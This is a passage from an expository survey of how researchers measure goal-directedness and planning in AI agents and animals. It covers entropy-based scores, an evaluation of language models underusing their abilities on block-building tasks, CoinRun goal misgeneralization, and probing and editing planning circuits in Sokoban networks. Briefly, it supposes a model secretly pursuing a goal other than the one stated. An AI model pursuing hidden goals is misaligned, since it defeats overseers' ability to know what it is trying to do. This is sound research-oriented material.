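In their grid world, a device chooses its move based on what is in the square ahead and the direction of its last move. There are more than 10¹⁴ such rules. An agent heads for one of four coloured balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the moves, so a lower number means a better fit.

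| Observed moves | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference between the two numbers gives the odds. Going straight to a balloon favours an agent by exp(6.85), or over 900 to 1. The roundabout route favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because a hard-to-reach balloon gives more chances to see evidence of a goal.

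The answer depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer allows. The agent that switches balloons counts as an agent only if the observer allows for agents that change their minds. Without that option, the number for the agent hypothesis rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the method strongly favours the device hypothesis. The random walker is classified as a device with 92% probability, although neither hypothesis describes it well. The method has no category for "neither", whereas MEG would give random behaviour a score of 0.

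### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A low MEG may only reflect a lack of skill, the confusion that Arghal and colleagues warn about. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of skill. Their measure is

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return possible with the agent's abilities − random return)

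For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, GD depends on how well the mouse can smell, while MEG is 0.19 regardless. A random mouse's average utility is 0, and this mouse's is 0.6. If its sense of smell is only good enough to find the cheese 80% of the time, the best it could do is also 0.6, so its GD is 1. If it can smell perfectly, the best it could do is 1, so its GD is 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on tasks with simulated blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers first asked it only to measure a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made similar errors and always stacked the two blocks it had measured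 as tallest. They used the builder's average result as the best return possible with the model's abilities.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but they still seemed to fall somewhat short on tasks that required measuring.

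A model's performance often did not match its goal-directedness (GD). In a task with random disturbances and irrelevant text, no model built perfect towers, but two models still had very high GD because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, so its GD was lower.

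The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and their tendency to rebuild a tower after it collapsed mostly followed that order. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained far below what its abilities allowed. Longer conversations did not fully explain the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation than when the models managed the whole task themselves.

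The method assumes that a model tries its best when its abilities are tested on their own. A model that was equally careless in both settings would get a GD of 1. Everitt and colleagues also measure only how well a model pursues the goal stated in the prompt. If training had taught a model to keep its answers short, it might stop measuring early to pursue that goal. A low GD can therefore reflect a competing goal as easily as a lack of goals. The tests date from March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

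### Four mice with the same score

None of these measures can distinguish between the four mice that go up, up, right, right in training. Mouse A searches for a route to the cheese, B takes any step that brings it closer, C heads for the corner, and D replays memorised moves. Suppose each episode lasts four moves, each in one of four directions. Random choice then produces any particular sequence with probability 1/256. If *n* sequences tie for best under a reward, that reward's best predictor gives each a probability of 1/*n*, and MEG is log(256/*n*).

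| Candidate reward | Best sequences | MEG for A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the cheese | 6 | 3.75 |
| Reaching the top-right corner | 6 | 3.75 |
| 10 for the cheese, plus 1 for each step that ends in the top-left cell | 1 | 5.55 |

The third reward gets the maximum score, although the mice enter the top-left cell only because of the tie-breaking rule. A reward for the moves themselves would also score 5.55. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for some utility over its own actions, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

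The other two measures have the same limitation. Orseau and colleagues' probabilities depend only on the observed moves, which are identical. Everitt and colleagues' measure is 1 for every mouse, because each one reaches the cheese every time.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that a goal-directed system reaches the same end from many starting points. An observer can't tell from one trip across town that a car drives itself, and would have to vary the starting point and the traffic to find out. The training mazes have only one starting point and one position for the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues similarly note that MEG applies only to the situations in which the observer measured it, and suggest that measuring it after deliberately changing the environment might help.

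### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence, so even unlimited testing of their behaviour would not reveal the difference.

His example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and outputs the next line. A judge would take it for an ordinary person, although it only looks up stored lines.

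The same construction works for mazes. Someone could run A in every possible maze, record its move from every position, and give the resulting table to a fifth mouse. This mouse would behave exactly as A does wherever the cheese was, so the two would get the same score on every behavioural measure, even though A searches for a route and the fifth mouse only looks up each move in the table.

In reply, Ben-Yami (2005, *Behaviorism and psychologism*) agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, whatever its internal processes. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that someone else whispers to him. This argument does not help much with the mazes, because nothing in the fifth mouse's moves sets it apart from A.

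Interpretationists, following Dennett, hold instead that a system's having a goal just consists in its having dispositions such that the goal best explains what it does and would do. By that standard, the fifth mouse wants the cheese as much as A does, while D, which acts from habit, does not want it. An interpretationist can still accept that only A looks ahead, so Block's argument is a stronger objection to behavioural tests of planning than to behavioural tests of goals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

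Complete tables are also too large to build. If each of 100 cells can be open or walled, there are about 10³⁰ mazes, more than any network could store individually. A network that reliably solves new mazes must therefore have learned something more compact than a table. That could be a search procedure like A's, or a set of rules of thumb for choosing each move without looking further ahead.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

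Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure how goal-directed a system is. In their view, a score such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

Some of their counterexamples are weak. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, and another in a grid where every route ends in the same black hole. In both cases random wandering is as good as any other behaviour, so it looks the same as pursuing the goal. MEG is 0 in both, which is sensible when the behaviour offers no evidence about whether the mouse is pursuing the goal.

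Their point about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, something to stop its hunger, or cheese now but not later. An observer can always add another condition to the goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both versions. This is non-identifiability again, and it affects the measurement of goal-directedness because the observer has to choose the candidate goals before calculating a score.

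They also add a second mouse that competes for the cheese. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, so it would need game theory to handle this case, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Language models that negotiate with people or one another raise a similar problem.

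Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system would not avoid the problem, because the same goal can take many internal forms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. However, different weights can produce the same behaviour, and a classifier trained on so few examples might easily miss what those weights have in common. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifier could explain the failure. The result is also weak evidence about probes, which read activations rather than weights.

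Samengo points out that the observer also chooses where the agent ends. Her example is a gas in two chambers, with a tiny demon that opens a door only for molecules moving left. The gas seems to have the goal of shrinking into the left chamber if the observer ignores the demon, but not if the observer counts the demon as part of the system. With a language model, the observer similarly has to decide whether the agent is the network alone or also includes its instructions, stored notes and the program that calls it repeatedly. A goal written in the notes belongs to the agent only if the observer includes the notes.

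Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that the measures can be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings. They prefer to watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, though they admit that such simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for the models.

This is closer to MacDermott and colleagues' position than the title suggests, since they too describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Once the observer has chosen the variables, the result is fixed. The 80% mouse scores 0.19 on getting cheese, whoever does the scoring. It also scores 0.19 on getting something yellow, as long as no maze contains another yellow object, such as a lemon.

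## Behavioural tests that separate a goal from a habit

All four mice score the same on every measure of goal-directedness when an observer sees them only in their training mazes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something and watch what the mice do next. Psychologists have run such tests on animals for decades, originally to find out whether a rat presses a lever to get food or merely out of habit.

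### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981) published the classic test in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe it in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. One group then ate pellets and received an injection that made them ill, several times over, until they ate fewer pellets. A control group had the pellets and the illness at separate times.
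3. Both groups went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

The first group should now press less than the second if the rats press to get pellets, and just as much if the lever simply triggers a press. The lever must deliver no pellets in the last stage, because a sickening pellet would punish the press that produced it and so weaken even a habit. The first group pressed less, so the pellets' current value affected the rats' behaviour.

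*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a stricter version in which two levers deliver different foods and the experimenter spoils only one of the foods. A rat that was merely unwell or discouraged would press both levers less.

Rats can also fail the devaluation test. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats kept pressing for food they would have refused to eat. Long practice tends to produce such habits, but other conditions matter too. Rats that could earn food throughout a long session formed a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, while rats that could earn it only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054. Rats trained with the tone did form a habit when every tone brought food, but not when only half the tones did. Bouton also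 reports that a new setting or an unexpected reward can make a habitual action goal-directed again, so the result of a devaluation test may hold only under the conditions tested.

Continued pressing is weak evidence of habit unless the experimenter knows that the devaluation worked. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats whose food had been devalued pressed the lever as often as before but visited the food tray less, so they had evidently learned that the food was bad. Balleine and colleagues found a subtler problem. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, then injected them with a drug that causes illness. Half were injected immediately and the other half, the controls, six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar water. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action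 less often than the controls, but the first action about as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after the illness also cut back on the first action. The first action had looked like a habit only because the rats had not yet experienced how unpleasant the sugar water had become.

Passing the test requires very little planning. The rat only needs to predict one step ahead, that this lever produces that food. A system can also plan well and still fail. If the cheese were poisoned, Mouse A would still work out the shortest route to it, because it has no way to change how much it wants cheese.

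The test is also hard to apply to a trained network. A network with fixed weights receives no reward after training, so the experimenter has none to spoil. An experimenter can tell a language model in the prompt that an outcome is now worthless, or give a model such as GPT-OSS-20B a key it does not need. But a change in behaviour might then show only that the model follows instructions.

### The two-step task

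Psychologists call a strategy model-free if it repeats actions that earned rewards before, and model-based if it uses knowledge of where each action leads. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task in which the two strategies lead to different choices (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011).

On each trial, a person picks one of two symbols, A or B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers another pair of symbols, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

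Suppose someone picks A, lands on the blue screen by an unlikely transition, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of blue's value and takes into account that B usually leads to blue. If the estimated value of blue rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while pink stays at 0.5, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.57, so this learner switches to B.

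Seventeen people each did about 200 trials. On average, they were more likely to repeat a choice that had paid, as model-free learning predicts. But the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, and the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

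Akam and colleagues showed by simulation that simple rules can look like planning in tasks like this. They used a reduced version with one option on each screen, in which one screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. One of their simulated agents chooses A after a win on pink and B after a win on blue, and does the opposite after a loss. This fixed rule doesn't use any information about where A or B leads, yet the standard analysis classifies the agent as model-based. An analysis that includes earlier trials can distinguish it from a true model-based agent, because its choice depends only on the last trial, while a model-based agent's choice also depends on earlier ones.

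Another of their agents, which is harder to detect, keeps a running estimate of which screen currently gives more reward and has a fixed response for each possibility. It earned about as much as the model-based agent, and its choices looked very similar, even in how they depended on events several trials earlier. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by comparing how well each strategy fit the choices, but that works only if the observer has thought of the right alternative strategy.

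People and animals also have little reason to plan in the original task. In the simulations, the model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free agent on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise finds no gain from planning in this task.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a countermeasure in which the transitions reverse from time to time, so that A starts leading mostly to blue. This breaks any fixed rule that links a win on pink to choosing A. It would not stop an agent that also tracked which transitions were currently common and had a stored response to each of the four combinations. A network with memory, trained on many rounds of the task, could plausibly learn such a rule.

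### Moving the coin

With a trained network, moving the target is often easier than devaluing it. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but in the test levels its position was random.

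An agent whose goal is the coin should stop for it wherever it is. The trained agent often ran on to the end of the level instead, as it would if it had learned to reach the end. It still got past the obstacles on the way, so lack of skill does not explain this.

Counting collected coins is not enough to identify the goal, since an agent that runs to the right will collect many coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. The trained agent collected the real coin more often than that, so it was apparently not completely indifferent to coins.

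*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, used a similar comparison and reached a more sceptical conclusion. Its standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and reports that it kept moving right, past the coin. The paper also presents an agent that did learn to go for the coin, but that agent had continued learning in the test levels, without reward information.

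More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the more often the coin was in a random place during training, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The test is strong evidence against the coin being the agent's main goal, but "reach the end of the level", "reach the wall" and "keep going right" would all produce the same run. To distinguish between these goals, an experimenter could put a wall in the middle of a level or start the agent at the right-hand end.

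### Three changes to the mouse's maze

The same approach works on the four mice in the 3 by 3 grid, which all start in the bottom-left cell. Mouse A searches for a route to the cheese, B steps closer to it, C steps towards the top-right corner, and D replays "up, up, right, right". The table shows where each mouse ends up.

| Change to the maze | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese |
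| Cheese moved to the bottom right | Cheese | Cheese | Top-right corner | Top-right corner |
| Cell above the start blocked | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese | Bottom-right corner |
| Cell above the start blocked and cheese moved to the top left | Cheese | Never leaves the start | Top-right corner | Bottom-right corner |

Moving the cheese separates mice A and B, which track it, from C and D, which do not. Blocking the usual route identifies D, which bumps into the obstacle twice and then goes right twice. B and C get round the obstacle without planning, because going right also brings them closer to where they are heading.

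The last change forces a detour. The cheese is two cells above the start, with the obstacle in between, so the only way to reach it is right, up, up, left. The first step increases the distance to the cheese from two cells to three. B will not take that step, but A does because it has searched the whole route.

A fifth mouse can pass this test while considering only its next step. Suppose it has practised in the detour maze and learned a value for each cell, which is the best return available from there. With γ = 0.9, these values are 0.73 at the start, 0.81 for the cell to the right of the start, 0.9 for the centre and 1 for the cell next to the cheese. If the mouse always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value, and takes the cheese when next to it, it goes right, up, up, left. As with the potentials in the corridor, the mouse can use these values to choose each move without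 searching.

Adding the obstacle after training is a better test. If the mouse learned its values on the open grid with the cheese at the top left, the start has a value of 0.9, because the cheese used to be two steps away. The mouse goes right, the only way out. From there, the start and the centre both have a value of 0.9, so it is as likely to turn back as to go on. Mouse A, which searches the maze in front of it, goes straight to the cheese on its first attempt.

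Even a first attempt is inconclusive if the mouse is a neural network trained on thousands of mazes. The network may have learned rules of thumb that accurately estimate the value of every cell in a maze it has never seen.

### Time to think

Another test changes how long the agent can compute before it moves, rather than changing the maze. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) applied it to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error, with no explicit model of the game and no built-in search.

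The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one step to the next, so the experimenters could give it extra computing time by making it stand still at the start of a level. The extra time should help an agent that improves a plan as it computes, but not one whose response is fixed when it first processes the level. The network solved considerably more levels with the extra time.

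*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated the test on a similar agent. The agent solved more levels with up to five steps of waiting than with none, on sets of 1,000 levels harder than those it had trained on. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the gain was largest on levels with longer solutions, where a plan should matter most. The benefit of waiting did not track how much work A\*, a standard search algorithm, needed for each level, so if the network searches, it probably does so differently from A\*.

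The gain could have other causes. A recurrent network may need several steps to process a complicated level. The link with solution length makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but longer solutions may also come with more complicated layouts. A lack of improvement would also be hard to interpret. Mouse A is the only planner of the four, but waiting would not help it because it finishes its search of a 3 by 3 grid before its first move.

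*An investigation of model-free planning* also tested how well the agent learned from little data. Even after training on a small set of levels, it did well on new ones. This counts against memorisation, because an agent that memorises solutions needs to have seen similar levels, whereas a planner can apply the rules of Sokoban to any level. But good rules of thumb can also transfer to new levels. The thinking-time result is stronger evidence for planning, and researchers have since followed it up by examining the network's activations.

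### Inferring how many moves ahead a player looks

In a board game, an observer can build models of players that search to different depths and check which best predicts a player's moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues did this in 2023 with people playing four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 by 9 board, trying to line up four. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and adapts it to language models.

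The model player scores positions by counting patterns such as three in a row and pieces near the centre. To evaluate a move, it searches possible continuations, scores the final positions, and assumes that each side picks its best option at every turn. It then chooses moves with probability proportional to the exponential of their values.

Suppose move X leads to a position that scores 3, but the opponent's best reply lowers the score to −5. Move Y leads to a position that scores 1, and the best reply lowers it to 0. A player who looks only one move ahead picks X 88% of the time, while a player who also considers the reply picks Y more than 99% of the time. An observer who sees enough such choices can tell which kind of player is choosing, if the scoring rule is right.

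According to Chen and colleagues, this method gives a search depth of four to six plies for human players (a ply is one move by one player), and a greater depth for stronger players. People seem to search less in games they have just learned. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), a model that looked one ply ahead predicted their moves slightly better than one that looked three plies ahead, but the difference largely vanished near the end of a game.

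Chen and colleagues ran a tournament among 27 language models, with four games between every pair. Fourteen of the models expose their full written reasoning, so the researchers could read which continuations those models had considered. They had GPT-5 convert each of 9,696 pieces of reasoning into a tree of the moves it mentioned. The models' average tree depths ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies. Models that considered more first moves won more often, while depth made no significant difference once this breadth was taken into account.

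They then compared ways of using the tree to predict the move. One model player used the whole tree. Another was myopic, meaning that it scored only the positions immediately after each first move. The myopic player predicted every language model's choices better. On turns where the two predictions differed and one was right, the myopic player was right 1,236 times and the full-tree player 512 times. Chen and colleagues also deleted selected paragraphs of reasoning and found that the chosen move depended mostly on the shallow parts. They conclude that language models write out deep look-ahead but fail to act on it.

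This is good evidence that a written plan need not guide the decision, but much weaker evidence that the models did not look ahead at all. The trees contain only moves that a model mentioned, so they omit any look-ahead in its hidden layers. If a model silently worked out the opponent's reply and then described a move as strong, the myopic player could still predict the choice well. The myopic scoring rule also includes some look-ahead, since three in a row is valuable because of what can happen next. As in the corridor, an observer who assumes a better scoring rule will infer a shallower search.

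The comparison with people is also uneven, because the observers inferred human depth from moves but read the language models' depth from text. The analysis leaves out proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 because their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

### What competence at many goals implies

The tests so far try to detect planning in an agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead ask what an agent must know to succeed at many different goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has no settled meaning. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, P(*s*′|*s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

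Their agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be optimal, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The theorem is that an observer can then work out every transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

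√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the probability is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle 101 sub-goals and at most 0.01 when it can handle 10,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. The observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can step left and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or step right and then have the door open more than *k* times. The agent's first step shows which outcome it is betting on. The door has a 0.65 probability of opening more than six times, so at *k* = 6 a good agent steps right. It has only a 0.38 probability of opening more than seven times, so at *k* = 7 the agent steps left. The observer can infer from the point where the agent switches that the door opens about seven times in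 ten.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The original theorem covers only agents that choose without randomness and see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, although the estimates are less accurate for agents that randomise. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

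None of the four mice meets the conditions, because none of them can be given a goal. A language model comes closer, since a prompt can describe a goal. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from the policy and the environment, this procedure infers the environment from the policy and the goal. The observer therefore has to assume that the agent is trying to achieve the goal it was given. If a model were secretly pursuing a different goal, its bets could reflect that goal, and the recovered probabilities could be wrong.

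The theorem implies that an agent competent at enough long goals must encode the information that planning requires, however it was trained. But Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their algorithm uses only the agent's choices, so it would recover the same probabilities from a planner and from a look-up table, like Block's, that stored all the planner's choices.

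They also prove that no such recovery is possible from an agent that is competent only at goals it must achieve with its very next move. They call such agents myopic, but this describes which goals an agent can achieve, not how it picks its moves. An agent with a good stored value for every cell under every goal would look only one step ahead and still meet the theorem's conditions. Its world model would be implicit in the stored values, and it would never have to simulate a route.

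## Planning inside game-playing networks

Behavioural tests can show that a network is probably planning, but they cannot show the computation behind a move. Games are good for studying that computation because researchers know the training reward and can often calculate the best plan. For the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* used A\* search to find optimal solutions, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. Researchers can compare a plan decoded from a network with such a solution and with the agent's later moves.

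### Decodable actions, causal plans and evaluating goals

Studies of these networks report three findings that are easy to confuse. The first is that future actions are decodable, meaning that a probe can predict them from the network's activations. The second is that plans are causal, meaning that changing the network's representation of future actions changes what the agent does. The third is that the network uses a representation of its goal to choose between plans.

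The mice on the 3 by 3 grid show why predicting a network's later moves with a probe, or changing them by editing the network, isn't enough to establish planning. Mouse B steps closer to the cheese each time and represents nothing about later moves. A probe might still predict its next three moves by computing them from the positions of the mouse and the cheese. Mouse D replays "up, up, right, right". If its network stores these moves as a list, an experimenter can change D's behaviour by changing an entry. The stored moves would then cause D's behaviour, although D doesn't compare routes or represent the cheese.

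Changing D's last entry changes only its last move. Mouse A searches for a route, so marking a cell near the end as blocked could change its first step. The most informative experiments therefore edit a later step and check whether an earlier one changes.

### Routes stored in a Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, looks inside a recurrent network of the kind that solves more Sokoban levels when it has more time to compute. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. The network learned from 250 million moves and has no built-in search.

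Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would track, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. The possible values are up, down, left, right and never. They trained linear probes to predict these values and checked the predictions against the rest of the episode. The smallest probe reads only the network's 32 activations for one square, so it has 160 weights and little capacity to compute a route itself. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board.

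They scored the probes with F1, which combines the fraction of squares marked "up" that really are "up" with the fraction of real "up" squares that the probe finds. A perfect score is 1. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a probe could do well by always answering "never". That answer is correct for the roughly nine squares in ten that no box will leave. The table gives the range of F1 over the four directions for the network's second layer.

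| Prediction | What the probe reads | From the network | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | One square | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent's direction | 3 by 3 patch | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Box's direction | One square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box's direction | 3 by 3 patch | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |

The one-square control is very weak because a single square of the picture contains almost no information about the walls and boxes around it. The 3 by 3 control is fairer, and the network still does more than twice as well, so future moves are clearly decodable.

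However, the network's plans can be decoded only in the right format. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes with 10,240 weights, which read a whole layer, predicted the next ten actions only a little better than probes that read the board. The network seems to store its route as directions tied to places on the board, so an observer who looked only for a list might have concluded that it had no plan.

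### Editing the routes

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. A linear probe has 32 weights for each answer, and adding the weights for "never" to a square's 32 numbers pushes the network towards representing that square as one the agent will never enter. The researchers did this along the short route and added an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

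| Route edited | Layer | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sent the agent the long way in about 30% of the levels, so a modest success rate would mean little without this control. The results also varied widely between the five sets of random weights. Even so, the trained edits did much better than the random ones in every row except perhaps the first box row, where the gap was smaller.

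When the experimenters added only the arrow, without the "never" edits, success fell, especially for the agent's own route. The network's representation of squares further along a path therefore seems to affect which path the agent starts on.

A set of 200 harder levels provides a more direct test. In each, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Without extra time, the agent solved none of these levels. Bush and colleagues added an arrow to the square at the mouth of the corridor, representing the agent entering the corridor later on. With this edit, the agent could push the box out of the way first and solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The edit was highly successful in the second layer, where adding an arrow for the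 correct first push worked no better than random edits. Changing a later step therefore altered an earlier one, which editing Mouse D's list could not do.

Whether the network evaluates its plans is less certain. The decoded routes change as the network computes. In one level, the route first pushes a box down a corridor, then changes to a longer one that leaves the corridor open. In another, the routes for two boxes first lead to the same target, then one of them changes to a different target. However, Bush and colleagues chose these examples from levels they had designed for the purpose. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans also become more accurate while the agent stands still, but this doesn't show that the network improves them by comparing their outcomes.

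### How the routes form

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* examined a similar network on standard hard levels. Its probes predicted box directions with an F1 of 0.86 and agent directions with an F1 of 0.72. Editing activations with the box probe changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases, but editing them with the agent probe changed the agent's direction as intended in only 7.1%. Some edits failed because they would have trapped a box against a wall. Counting a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked raised the figures to 82.5% and 20.7%. A probe can therefore predict an agent's moves fairly well but be of little use for changing them.

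In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to examine the weights of this network. It has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and they identified 59 that store future paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will later move right. The network forms these routes in four stages.

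1. Weights that respond to the picture mark short stretches of path next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights copy each stretch one square further, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. They copy straight ahead more strongly than round a corner.
3. Walls produce negative values. The copying weights carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets another route take over.
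4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. To test the third stage, Taufeeque and colleagues turned the negative values into positive ones. This stopped the path from retreating in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that represent moves within about ten steps, where negative values also have other uses.

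The account also led to a way to fix one of the network's failures. The network had trained on 10 by 10 levels, counting the outer wall, and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because its paths faded before they were complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. Four other separately trained networks had the same kinds of channels and copying weights.

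Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's action by editing channels. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box-path channels and 99.7% of the time for the channels that carry only the next action. The higher figure is weaker evidence of planning, because even Mouse B must represent its next move somewhere, and editing that representation would change the move. The path channels are better evidence because they represent moves far ahead, and because the weights show how information about a distant wall gets back to the square where the agent has to choose.

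An observer who had only the moves could not have discovered this, because a route that the network builds and then erases leaves no trace in what the agent does. The agent's failures could also mislead an IRL algorithm. If the agent blocks the corridor in level after level, an algorithm that assumes optimal play would have to infer that the agent prefers getting one box on a target now to finishing the level. But the same network, with the same reward, solves most of these levels after it has had time to think, so the failures came from incomplete plans.

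### Two turns ahead in chess

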